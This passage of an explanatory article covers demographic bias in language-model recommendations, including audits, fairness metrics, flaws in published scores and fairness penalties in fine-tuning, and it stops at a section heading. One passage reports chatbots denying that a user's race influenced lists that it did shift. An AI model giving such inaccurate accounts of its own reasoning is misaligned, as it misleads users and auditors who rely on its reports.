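# Reducing demographic bias in language-model recommendations: fairness-aware training and added context data

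## How language models make recommendations and where bias enters

A language model is a program that continues text, and many people now use one as an adviser. They ask for universities to apply to, jobs that would suit them or places to travel, and get back a short list. Demographic bias in these lists takes two main forms. The lists can leave out much of the world no matter who asks, and they can change with the asker's gender, nationality or income even when the rest of the request stays the same. Research on this bias grew out of older work on fairness in recommender systems, the software that picks films or products based on a user's past choices. In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early benchmark for chatbots. They varied eight sensitive attributes and found that ChatGPT's recommendations were unfair.

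*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested which universities and master's programmes language models suggest to final-year students. The requests mentioned no grades or interests, so the models had no information to tell the students' academic records apart. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the most frequent university and the most frequent programme were Cambridge and computer science for men, Edinburgh and data science for women, and Edinburgh and gender studies for transgender students. Recommendations also varied by nationality. When the request gave only a nationality, Google's Gemma-7B most often offered Americans the University of Chicago and business administration, and Nigerians Oxford and social policy.

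Audits in other fields have had mixed results. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) put 80,000 queries about job negotiations to four models, and every model set higher salary targets for men's names than for women's, by $1,594 to $15,915. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024) asked models for travel tips and stories about given countries. The tips for poorer countries were less distinctive and mentioned fewer locations, and the stories set there more often conveyed hardship and sadness. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scholars that models suggested with its own list, compiled from citation counts and expert judgement, and found no excess of male, white or developed-country researchers.

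### From predicting text to naming universities

A model writes its list one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, picks one and repeats. Pretraining sets those probabilities. The model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, guessing each next token, and after each batch of guesses an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the guesses a little better. The loss function measures how bad the guesses are. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the usual one is

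$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. It contains no term for fairness, and a topic with a thousand times more text has roughly a thousand times more pull on the parameters.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Changing every parameter takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often freeze each large matrix of parameters and train two thin matrices, called a LoRA adapter, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of width 8, they train about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable.

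The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including any instructions or user profile that the operator adds without showing the user. Retrieval fetches documents from a database or the web and adds them to the prompt. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that the model conditions its answer on the whole prompt, so a detail about the user can change the recommendations just as the request itself can. In their example, a high-school student asks which universities to consider, and the model recommends prestigious institutions. If the student adds that they are Black, the model recommends historically Black colleges instead. It does the same if the student only mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

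### Three set-ups

Studies of bias put language models to work in three different ways, and a result from one set-up need not hold in another.

In the chatbot set-up, a person types a request and the model answers from what it learned in training, without a record of past choices or a list to pick from. The university requests work like this. Anyone can audit a commercial chatbot this way, since it takes only a prompt. But there is usually no right answer to compare the recommendations with. For example, nobody knows which university an invented student should have chosen.

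A fine-tuned recommender's suggestions can be compared with users' actual choices. Developers write out users' histories as text, such as the films each person watched in order, and train the model to predict the next film. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, describe how this turns recommendation into language generation, so that one model with one loss can predict ratings, choose the next item and write explanations. Testers hide a film the user went on to choose, then measure how often it appears in the model's list (the hit rate) and how near the top it ranks (NDCG). They can do this separately for men and women.

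When a language model works as a re-ranker, it orders or picks from a fixed list of candidates drawn up by another program. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes research assistants that work similarly, scoring candidate papers, highlighting one or more and giving reasons. Even a fair re-ranker cannot restore a university that is missing from the candidates, and an auditor who looks only at the final list may blame the re-ranker for the omission. Hou and colleagues found that the order of the candidates also affects the output. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations, cites this finding to explain why it used open-ended questions.

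### What counts as bias, and against whom

Representation bias means that some groups, countries or institutions appear in recommendations far less often than a stated reference share. In the university audit, for instance, 52–80% of the suggestions went to the United States and the United Kingdom. This bias can occur even when all users get the same recommendations. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that models preferred largely the same brands and cultures whatever persona the user had, and often favoured American ones more than their global competitive position would warrant.

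A model shows stereotyping bias when the options it recommends follow stereotypes about the user's gender, nationality or class instead of the user's stated interests. Born and colleagues had models rank 25 terms a candidate might negotiate. The models ranked parental leave as more important for candidates with women's names (an odds ratio of 2.26) and company shares as more important for those with men's names, though no prompt mentioned children or preferences.

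Stereotyping users and favoring certain options overall are separate faults, and a model can have one without the other. If it suggests nursing to every woman and engineering to every man, then with equal numbers of women and men it suggests both professions equally often, but every suggestion follows a gender stereotype. If it recommends the same five American universities to everyone, it will pass any test that compares users with one another, even though it leaves out universities in every other country.

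Not every difference in recommendations between users reflects a stereotype. Kantharuban and colleagues tested seven chatbots' recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods for four American racial groups. When users wrote "keep in mind, I am Black", the lists shifted strongly towards places with more Black people, which is arguably what such a user wants. The lists shifted less, but still significantly, when users only mentioned something associated with a group, and that shift is much harder to defend as personalisation. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Das and Sakib, 2024) treats the interests users express as preference, and large, lasting divergences that the system has amplified as bias, so the boundary between the two is a matter of degree.

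Recommendations can be unfair to users or to the items recommended. User-side fairness means that people in different groups get equally good or equivalent recommendations. A film recommender lacks it if it correctly predicts women's next choices less often than men's. Item-side fairness means that the things recommended, or those who provide them, get a fair share of exposure. A sound Ghanaian university, for example, loses applicants if it is never recommended. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, a survey of 77 papers, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) class the university audit as two-sided, a label they use only for work that assesses both users and items.

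Much of the research on item-side fairness studies popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that already have many clicks, ratings or citations over others. This research compares popular items with obscure ones, without considering anyone's gender or country. Popularity bias and demographic bias overlap, since the most famous universities are mostly in rich countries, but reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. Replacing Harvard with a little-known college in Ohio reduces popularity bias but doesn't add any Nigerian universities to the recommendations. Ma and colleagues found that studies rarely look explicitly at social bias on the item side, partly because data on providers' protected attributes are seldom available. So when a paper reports a gain in "fairness", it helps to check first which groups it compared. The evidence on popularity bias is also mixed. Lichtenberg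 and colleagues, whose work *Invisible to the Machine* also reviews, found a language-model recommender less biased towards popular items than classical methods that rely on the behaviour of similar users.

### Sources of bias

Ma and colleagues group the causes of unfairness into four mechanisms. Linguistic and knowledge bias comes from the pretraining text. Social and attribute bias appears when recommendations vary with traits that the user states or the model infers. Data and propensity bias comes from records of what users clicked or bought. System and optimisation bias comes from design choices such as the wording of prompts and the order of candidates. Several of these may affect a given answer, and an audit of outputs alone cannot separate them.

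Uneven coverage in the training data is the most obvious possible explanation for the missing countries. Shailya and colleagues note that a model trained on web text sees far more about American universities than Brazilian ones, though their audit did not test this explanation against the training text. Short lists probably add to the omissions. If a model ranks a Brazilian university fourth for every student in the world, that university will never appear in a list of three, however much the model has learned about it.

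Pretraining text also associates demographic groups with types of work, and the model learns those associations. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to advise on fictional pupils. When the description contained little more than a label, the models rated the prospects of a "low-income" pupil after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student" on a four-point scale, and those of an "affluent" pupil 0.39 points higher. The researchers suggest that models fill gaps in the information with demographic associations.

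Associations may show in the wording of an answer even when they do not show in the options. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 three times for job suggestions for each of 24 invented Italian graduates. They found no significant gender difference in job titles or industries, but a clear one in adjectives. GPT-5 used relational and emotional adjectives 27 times for women and 11 times for men. With only 72 answers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in job titles.

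The learned associations do not always favour the groups one would expect. Adamczyk and colleagues found that African American girls got more favourable college advice than a student with no demographic label. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose between researchers requesting things such as a paywalled article, and GPT, Gemini and Claude favoured those from low-income countries. Large and small models favoured opposite groups. The university audit tested only three models, each with 7–8 billion parameters, so its findings may not apply to larger ones.

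The histories that fine-tuned recommenders learn from are another source of bias, and fine-tuning can also amplify bias left over from pretraining. Das and Sakib argue that a feedback loop can push even an initially balanced system out of balance. If early users mostly watch big-budget films, the model recommends more of them, even to people who have shown an interest in independent cinema. Those people then watch some of the recommended films, and their clicks are used in the next round of training.

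The prompt can also introduce bias. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) asked five models 100 questions unrelated to place, adding a user location from each of 193 countries in turn. Llama 3.1-8B referred to the country in 0.04% of its answers when the prompt contained no location, and in 31.7% when the location appeared in both the hidden instructions and a user profile. The rate was still 2.86% when the location was set to "Unknown", so the presence of a profile alone had some effect. The questions did not ask for recommendations, but many deployed chatbots receive a user's location this way.

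Deleting every personal detail from the prompt does not make the recommendations neutral either. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed all signs of identity, the recommendations were still close to those White users received, and users from other groups had to disclose more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them equally well.

### Four places to intervene

Ma and colleagues group the remedies by the stage at which they act. The groups require different levels of access to the system, so the access developers have often determines their choice before they consider how well the remedies work.

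| Level | What changes | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt | The ability to edit the prompt | Results vary with wording and model; bias in the parameters remains |
| Data | The histories or examples used for training | The training data | Depends on the quality of the altered examples; misses bias that enters later |
| Model | The loss function, the parameters or added adapters | The parameters and the training process | May not carry over to other tasks, data sets or models |
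| Output | The way the model picks tokens, or the order of the finished list | The candidates or the decoding step | Limited by which candidates are there to choose from |

Instructions to avoid bias, extra facts about the user and retrieved documents all work at the input level, because they don't change the model's parameters. A fairness-aware loss works at the model level by adding a penalty, weight or constraint for unequal treatment to the usual prediction error. Reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, falls between the data and model levels because it changes the examples' share of the loss but not the examples themselves.

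Someone who rents a closed commercial model can normally access only its input and output. Ma and colleagues say that changing the data or the model can address deeper sources of bias, but requires more access than this. They also say that fairness does not always reduce accuracy, because removing a spurious correlation can improve both. However, most of the methods they reviewed have been tested only on single, static lists, and researchers have largely not explored whether the gains last through a long conversation or repeated rounds of user feedback.

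## Deciding what a fair list is and measuring the gap

Before measuring bias, an auditor has to decide what an unbiased list would look like. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the definitions in use for language models and finds no clear agreement on which one to apply where. For recommendations, the choice is mostly among four targets, and a model can meet one but miss another badly. The targets are identical lists for every group, equal rates, equal benefit to users, and exposure in proportion to a reference share.

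### Identical lists

The strictest target is counterfactual invariance, meaning that the list stays the same when only a demographic detail changes. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) defines it for a single user. Let $h_u$ stand for everything about user $u$ that does not depend causally on the attribute, and $L(h_u, a)$ for the list the model gives when the user belongs to group $a$. The model is fair to that user if

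$$L(h_u, a) = L(h_u, a') \quad \text{for every pair of groups } a, a'$$

If the model picks its words partly at random, the two sides only need to have the same distribution.

The counterfactual test follows from this definition. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), for example, uses two prompts with the same preference profile that differ only in the sentence "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". The test takes few resources, needs no correct answer to compare with, and works even if one group is tiny.

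Closing these gaps doesn't have to make recommendations worse. *FAIDER* (2026) describes a method that steers the choice of items while the model writes its list. Across two data sets and two models, the softer version of the method cut the counterfactual gap by 19.8% to 44.8% compared with FACTER, an earlier method that repairs the prompt. In some cases it also found slightly more of the items users had chosen than the untreated model did, presumably because those users didn't like some of the stereotyped items.

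*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the main objection, that current counterfactual scores cannot distinguish biased treatment from legitimate personalisation. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* that a model whose lists never change may not be personalising at all. Invariance also does not improve item-side fairness.

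### Equal rates

Demographic parity is looser. It requires the model to recommend each option at the same rate to each group:

$$P(i \in L \mid A = a) = P(i \in L \mid A = b)$$

for every option $i$ and every pair of groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men ask what to study, and the model suggests computer science to 30 of each. Parity holds for computer science, even if the 30 women all wanted to read history.

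When the users are invented and every profile appears once in each group, identical lists guarantee equal rates. With real users, rates can differ between groups even if changing a user's stated group never changes the list, so it is useful to measure parity as well. For example, a model's recommendations might be unaffected by the word "woman" but vary with hobbies or first names that are more common among women. Counting who gets recommended engineering jobs would reveal a gap that changing the word would miss.

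If more men than women in the sample ask about engineering, recommending it to both groups at equal rates would mean overriding what people asked for. Estimates of these rates also become unstable when group sizes are very unequal, as *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* points out. With ten transgender users in the data, a single recommendation moves their rate by ten percentage points.

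### Equal benefit

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, argue that lists may differ as long as they serve each user equally well. They imagine a user who enjoys comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt gives the user's gender as female, most of the list changes, but it still has two films the user liked, as many as the neutral list. They call this fair. When the prompt describes a female teenager, the list closely resembles the neutral one but contains none of the films the user liked, and they call that unfair. Under an invariance test, which checks whether the list stays the same, the first list would be unfair and the second fair.

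Testers usually measure benefit with the hit rate or NDCG. The hit rate at $K$ is the share of users whose hidden item appears among the model's $K$ recommendations. NDCG also takes account of position. With one hidden item at rank $r$, a user's score is

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

and zero if the item is missing. First place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. (With several hidden items, testers add up these values and divide by the highest total possible.) If a recommender finds the hidden film for 50% of men and 40% of women, the hit-rate gap is ten points.

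This target comes closest to what users care about, but it depends on how well the record of their past choices reflects their preferences. If a job site never showed a woman engineering posts, her past choices will include none, and a model that continues to leave them out will score well. A developer can also close the gap by making recommendations worse for men, so an audit should report recommendation quality for each group as well as the difference.

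### Exposure in proportion to a reference share

The fourth target concerns the options. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) distinguishes tests that reveal a sensitive attribute to the model from tests that compare its neutral recommendations with a preset target distribution. For universities, the simplest test of the second kind divides a country's share of the recommendations by its reference share. A result of 1 means proportionate exposure.

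The university audit by Shailya and colleagues uses a catalogue of 1,503 institutions from the QS World University Rankings. According to the shares they report, 197 are in the United States and 90 are in the United Kingdom, together 19% of the catalogue. Those two countries received 52–80% of the suggestions, or 2.7 to 4.2 times their share of the catalogue.

The size of the gap depends on the reference used to measure it. India has 46 universities in the catalogue, or 3%, but about a sixth of the world's people. A share based on the catalogue repeats the ranking's omissions, while one based on population doesn't account for how many places each country can offer foreign students. Neither is neutral, so an auditor should choose one before looking at the results and explain the choice. Ma and colleagues also warn that fairer exposure can conflict with relevance.

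### When groups should get different answers

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They argue that a good model must also recognise when a difference matters, an ability they call difference awareness. They give an example from American law, which allows a synagogue hiring an executive director to restrict its search to Reform Jews.

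Their test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer separates two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number on which it sees no difference. Let $D + E$ be the number of questions in the second half on which it separates the groups anyway. Then

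$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

A model with $A = 600$, $B = 100$, $C = 300$ and $D + E = 200$ would score 0.6 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. DiffAware therefore measures the share of real differences the model identifies, and CtxtAware measures the share of its distinctions that are correct.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on DiffAware and CtxtAware. The more capable of the ten models tested scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores, and some models then denied facts they had got right before, such as that women are overrepresented in a certain occupation.

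Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. However, some models made the same mistake in the first step, and correcting that step did not always improve the final answer. Neither study tested recommendations, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

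Kantharuban and colleagues did test recommendations, with about 120,000 invented requests for universities and neighbourhoods. For each list $R$ they computed the average share of people from the user's racial group $g$ in the places recommended:

$$\text{Mean Share}(R, g) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{people of group } g \text{ in } r}{\text{all people in } r}$$

The researchers think a model should take race into account when the user signals that it should, use neutral assumptions otherwise, and be open about which it is doing. The chatbots were not open enough. After each list, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced it. The universities GPT-4o recommended to Black users averaged 9.4% Black students when the request contained no sign of identity, 28.3% when the model acknowledged an influence, and 11.1% when it denied one. Every model significantly shifted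 its lists for non-White users, even when it denied an influence. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking the model whether it is biased.

Users stating their identity also doesn't justify every resulting change in recommendations. When users stated their race, the models emphasised science and engineering programmes for Asian students and agricultural ones for Black students, although saying that one is Black doesn't express an interest in farming. The personalised lists could also be very narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black covered 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in question, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's covered more than half.

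These findings suggest choosing a target for each attribute separately. Nationality can change a student's fees, visa and scholarships, and income changes what the student can pay, so identical lists would be a poor goal for either. Apart from single-sex colleges and some scholarships, gender has little bearing on which master's programme suits someone, so invariance is a sensible default for gender.

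### SNSR and SNSV

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* introduced two scores that later studies have often reused. The tester sends a neutral request, then the same request with each group named in turn, and measures how similar each group's list is to the neutral one. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of different items in both together. Averaging over many requests gives one figure per group, $\overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$. SNSR is the range of these figures, and SNSV is their standard deviation, although the V stands for variance:

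$$\text{SNSR} = \max_{a} \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_{a} \overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$$

$$\text{SNSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left( \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \mu \right)^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups and $\mu$ the mean of their similarities. Lower scores are supposed to mean fairer recommendations. In an invented example with one request, where each letter stands for a university, the lists might look like this:

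| Request | List | Jaccard similarity to the neutral list |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A, B, C, D | |
| Man | A, B, C, D | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Woman | A, B, C, E | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Non-binary person | A, B, E, F | 2/6 = 0.33 |

SNSR is 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. The groups differ from the mean similarity of 0.64 by 0.36, −0.04 and −0.31, which gives an SNSV of 0.27.

ChatGPT's figures in 2023 were lower. The researchers asked it for 20 titles that a fan of a given director or singer would like, using 500 directors and 500 singers. For films, Jaccard similarity to the neutral list varied most by country, from 0.57 to 0.38. At 0.57, a list shares about 15 titles with the neutral list, and at 0.38, about 11. The range for gender was 0.09. For music, the largest range was 0.06, between religions.

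Now suppose the man's list in the example were E, F, G, H, the woman's I, J, K, L and the non-binary person's M, N, O, P. These lists share no universities with each other or with the neutral list. All three similarities to the neutral list are zero, so SNSR and SNSV are also zero, which is the best possible result.

This happened when Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, asked three models for news titles based on a reading history and replaced "this user" with phrases such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The fairness scores for age tended towards zero because the lists for every age group had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones. The researchers point out that the models were not exceptionally fair.

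A milder form of the problem affects Deldjoo and Di Noia's results. To measure benefit, they kept only the recommended items that the user liked and computed the similarity between the two shortened lists. If each list had two films the user liked but the lists had no film in common, the similarity would be zero, although the benefit is the same. With ten items drawn at random from each user's history, SNSR for age fell from 0.0426 to 0.0045 when they switched to this measure. But the similarities also fell, from about 0.16 to 0.02, so the gap as a share of average similarity hardly changed, going from 26% to 22%. For gender, SNSR rose from 0.0010 to 0.0210.

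Reporting the similarities themselves also helps. Andre and colleagues define a group's bias as one minus the similarity between its list and the neutral list. In the example with no shared universities, every group would score 1, the worst score. Random variation can distort this measure. One of their models, Llama 3.2 3B, sometimes repeated the same song several times in a list, which probably made it look more biased than it was. Sending the neutral request twice and comparing the two answers shows how much of the difference is noise.

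Comparing everyone with the neutral list can also make a group look well treated just because it resembles the model's default user. In Kantharuban and colleagues' tests, the neutral recommendations were close to those White users received, and Andre and colleagues found that neutral users got mostly Western films. Comparing the groups' lists directly with one another avoids this problem.

Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale either. Besides Jaccard similarity, *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* uses SERP*, which gives more weight to shared items near the top. Jaccard similarity for its music lists reaches 0.80. The printed formula would then give a SERP* of at least 0.7, but the paper reports 0.25. The published SERP* values seem to be about a quarter of what the formula gives, which would shrink any SNSR computed from them by the same factor.

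### The university audit

Shailya and colleagues built 360 student profiles from three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. For each profile, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B all three attributes and asked for three universities and programmes where the student had a good chance of acceptance. Each model answered every request ten times. The researchers also used two other versions of the request, one that added an academic background and one that specified universities within reach of home.

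With three universities per answer, each model should have produced 10,800 suggestions for the basic request. The reported totals are 6,900 for Gemma, 10,994 for Mistral and 13,176 for Llama. Gemma named 96 different universities, Mistral 229 and Llama 481. Llama's higher total probably contributed to its lead in variety but can't explain all of it.

The models recommended less prestigious universities to students from lower economic classes. The audit scores a university's reputation from 0 to 1 by its world rank, and universities outside the top 1,200 score zero. Mistral's average was 0.96 for high-class students, 0.67 for moderate-class students and 0.57 for low-class students. If every university Mistral named had a rank, the drop from high-class to low-class students would be from around 44th place to around 514th. Llama's average fell from 0.90 to 0.79 and Gemma's from 0.65 to 0.55.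 Because unranked universities score zero, a few of them can lower an average a lot.

Shailya and colleagues call this digital gatekeeping, since many top universities offer scholarships to students who cannot pay. The models might have recommended lower-ranked universities because they were cheaper, but the audit did not check tuition fees. Even so, a poorer student who hears only about lower-ranked universities may never look for a scholarship at a better one.

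Gender affected how well the recommended programmes matched students' interests. The audit sorts subjects into five broad fields and measures the match as the Jaccard similarity between the student's fields and those of the recommended programmes. Men got the best matches from all three models. Gemma scored 0.51 for men, 0.45 for women and 0.35 for transgender students. Llama scored 0.79, 0.69 and 0.63 for the same groups, and Mistral scored 0.79, 0.72 and 0.72. Shailya and colleagues do not state which version of the request produced these scores, and the basic version mentions no interests. The requests that described a strong engineering background provide more direct evidence, because women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy.

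### Recomputing the audit's scores

The audit combines its measures into two scores. The Demographic Representation Score (DRS) is meant to show how well a university fits the student:

$$\text{DRS} = \frac{\text{Acc} + \text{Rep} + \text{Acad}}{3}, \qquad \text{Acc} = e^{-\lambda d}, \qquad \text{Rep} = \frac{1200 - \text{rank}}{1199}$$

Acad is the match of subjects, and $d$ is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's and the university's countries. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for moderate-class and 0.001 for low-class, so distance matters more for poorer students.

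The published DRS values do not follow this definition. They match an average of accessibility and reputation alone, and in the main table Llama's sum is divided by three instead of two:

| Model | Acc | Rep | DRS in the main table | (Acc + Rep) / 2 | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.134 | 0.592 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.388 |
| Llama | 0.315 | 0.848 | 0.388 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Mistral | 0.179 | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.553 |

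The last column adds the average of the three subject-match scores for each model. Mistral ranks first in the main table, but Llama ranks first when the same divisor is used for every model. A second table in the paper gives Llama's correct value, 0.581. Gemma's row for women has a smaller error. It lists accessibility as 0.1728, but the row's DRS and the overall average are both consistent with 0.1327.

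The accessibility figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a high-class student's accessibility cannot be lower than 0.135, but Gemma's average for that class is 0.125. For moderate-class students, Shailya and colleagues wanted values between 0.2 and 0.6 at distances of 6,000 to 8,000 km, but their constant gives 0.02 to 0.05. They may have computed the scores with different constants, or counted failed look-ups as zero.

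The Geographic Representation Score (GRS) describes a country. Let $N_c$ be the number of its universities in the catalogue and $n_c$ the number that the model named at least once. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{GRS}(c) = \sqrt{S_c \times Q_c}, \qquad S_c = \min\left(1, \frac{n_c / N_c}{N_c / 1503}\right)$$

The first factor, $S_c$, measures representation. The second, $Q_c$, is the average reputation of the universities the model named, weighted by how often it named each one. Reputation runs from 1 for the country's best-ranked university to 0 for its worst-ranked.

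India's GRS is zero with all three models, and Shailya and colleagues describe the country as completely invisible. But Llama did name one of the 46 Indian universities, which gives India a representation score of 0.71. That university's reputation score within India was zero, and because GRS is the geometric mean of the two scores, a zero in either makes GRS zero. An ordinary average would have been 0.35.

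Small countries have the opposite problem. If a model names only one of a country's universities, $S_c$ is $1503 / N_c^2$ (capped at 1), so any country with up to 38 universities in the catalogue gets a perfect score after one mention. The United States needs 26 universities named to get the same score. Gemma named 21 American universities and 4 of South Africa's 11, so it scores 0.81 for the United States, which counts as underrepresentation, and a perfect 1 for South Africa. $S_c$ doesn't depend on how often the model recommends a country's universities, so it hardly reflects the main finding that most suggestions go to two countries, which the simple ratio of shares shows at once.

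### What happens if a model trains on such a score

Shailya and colleagues propose fairness-aware losses as one possible remedy. Building such a loss from their scores could be riskier than using the scores in an audit, where a person can notice an odd number and go back to the lists. A training algorithm only changes the model in whatever way improves the number.

With GRS, a model could get full marks for 100 small countries by suggesting the best university in each one once. Those 100 suggestions would be less than 1% of 10,800, and the rest could all be for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom.

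DRS would do more harm. Take two students from the same country, one rich and one poor, whose home university ranks 1,000th. A top university 5,000 km away offers the same subjects, so the two universities differ only on the other two parts of the score, accessibility and reputation. For the rich student, these average 0.80 for the distant university and 0.58 for the home one. For the poor student, the averages are 0.50 for the distant university and 0.58 for the home one. A model trained to maximise DRS would therefore send the rich student abroad and keep the poor one at home, which is the pattern the audit criticises.

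A model can bring a penalty on SNSR alone to zero by giving every group the neutral list, or by giving every group a list that shares nothing with it. Adding average similarity to the objective rules out the second solution, but then the easiest solution is to ignore the user's group altogether, even where it should matter.

A developer can find many of these faults before any training by using a spreadsheet to score a few made-up models with obvious flaws. One could recommend the same three American universities to everyone, another could choose by gender stereotype, and a third could name each small country once and otherwise recommend only Oxford and Harvard. If any of them scores higher than a sensible list, the formula needs changing. After training, the developer should judge the model on measures that were not part of the objective, along with raw counts of what the model recommended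 to whom.

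## Adding a fairness term to the fine-tuning loss

Once a fairness formula ranks made-up models sensibly, a developer can build it into fine-tuning. The usual way is to add a penalty to the prediction loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda F(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction loss. The penalty $F$ is zero when the model meets the fairness target and grows with its distance from the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the prediction loss. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. When $\lambda$ is very large, the total loss is lowest for the most accurate model among those that meet the target.

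### How the weight moves the optimum

Suppose a model recommends a computing course to men with probability 0.60 and to women with probability 0.36. The training data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 36% of the women chose the course, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves both probabilities where they are. A simple penalty for demographic parity is the squared gap:

$$F = (p_m - p_w)^2 = (0.60 - 0.36)^2 = 0.0576$$

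The prediction loss, averaged over the two groups, is

$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.60 \log p_m + 0.40 \log(1 - p_m)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.36 \log p_w + 0.64 \log(1 - p_w)\right]$$

At the optimum, a small change in either probability must leave the total loss unchanged. For men, this means

$$\frac{p_m - 0.60}{2\,p_m(1 - p_m)} = -2\lambda\,(p_m - p_w)$$

and the condition for women has the same form with the opposite sign. Since $p(1-p)$ is close to one quarter for every probability in this range, the remaining gap is roughly $0.24 / (1 + 2\lambda)$. The exact solutions, rounded, are:

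| Weight $\lambda$ | Men | Women | Gap | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| Very large | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.029 |

Halving the gap reduces accuracy a quarter as much as closing it. The fairness term's weight has no natural unit, so it makes more sense to choose a tolerable gap and then search for the weight that produces it. Here a gap of 0.05 requires a weight of about 1.9, but another data set would require a different weight.

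The probability at which the groups converge depends on their sizes. If four-fifths of the examples came from men, both groups would end up at 0.55 instead of 0.48, because errors on men would make up most of the prediction loss.

Like any parity measure, this penalty also ignores what individual users asked for. Comparing pairs of requests that state the same interests and differ only in gender avoids that problem. A penalty on a single course title can also miss bias, because the model could recommend computing equally often to both groups and still send more women to a less technical course with a similar name. Penalising gaps across whole fields of study would prevent this.

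The penalty is hard to compute for a language model. The model writes its list token by token, so the developer can't simply read off the probability of recommending a course, as they could in the example. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of every possible list that contains the course. A developer can estimate it by generating many lists, but picking each token is a discrete choice, and ordinary gradient descent can't differentiate through that choice to update the parameters.

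Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, point out that many older fairness penalties need a ranking score for each item, which a model fine-tuned to write titles doesn't produce. Researchers have therefore applied fairness terms to things that are easier to reach, such as the weights of training examples or the vectors that represent users and items inside the model. (Fair reward models take a different route and score the finished list.)

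### Reweighting the training examples

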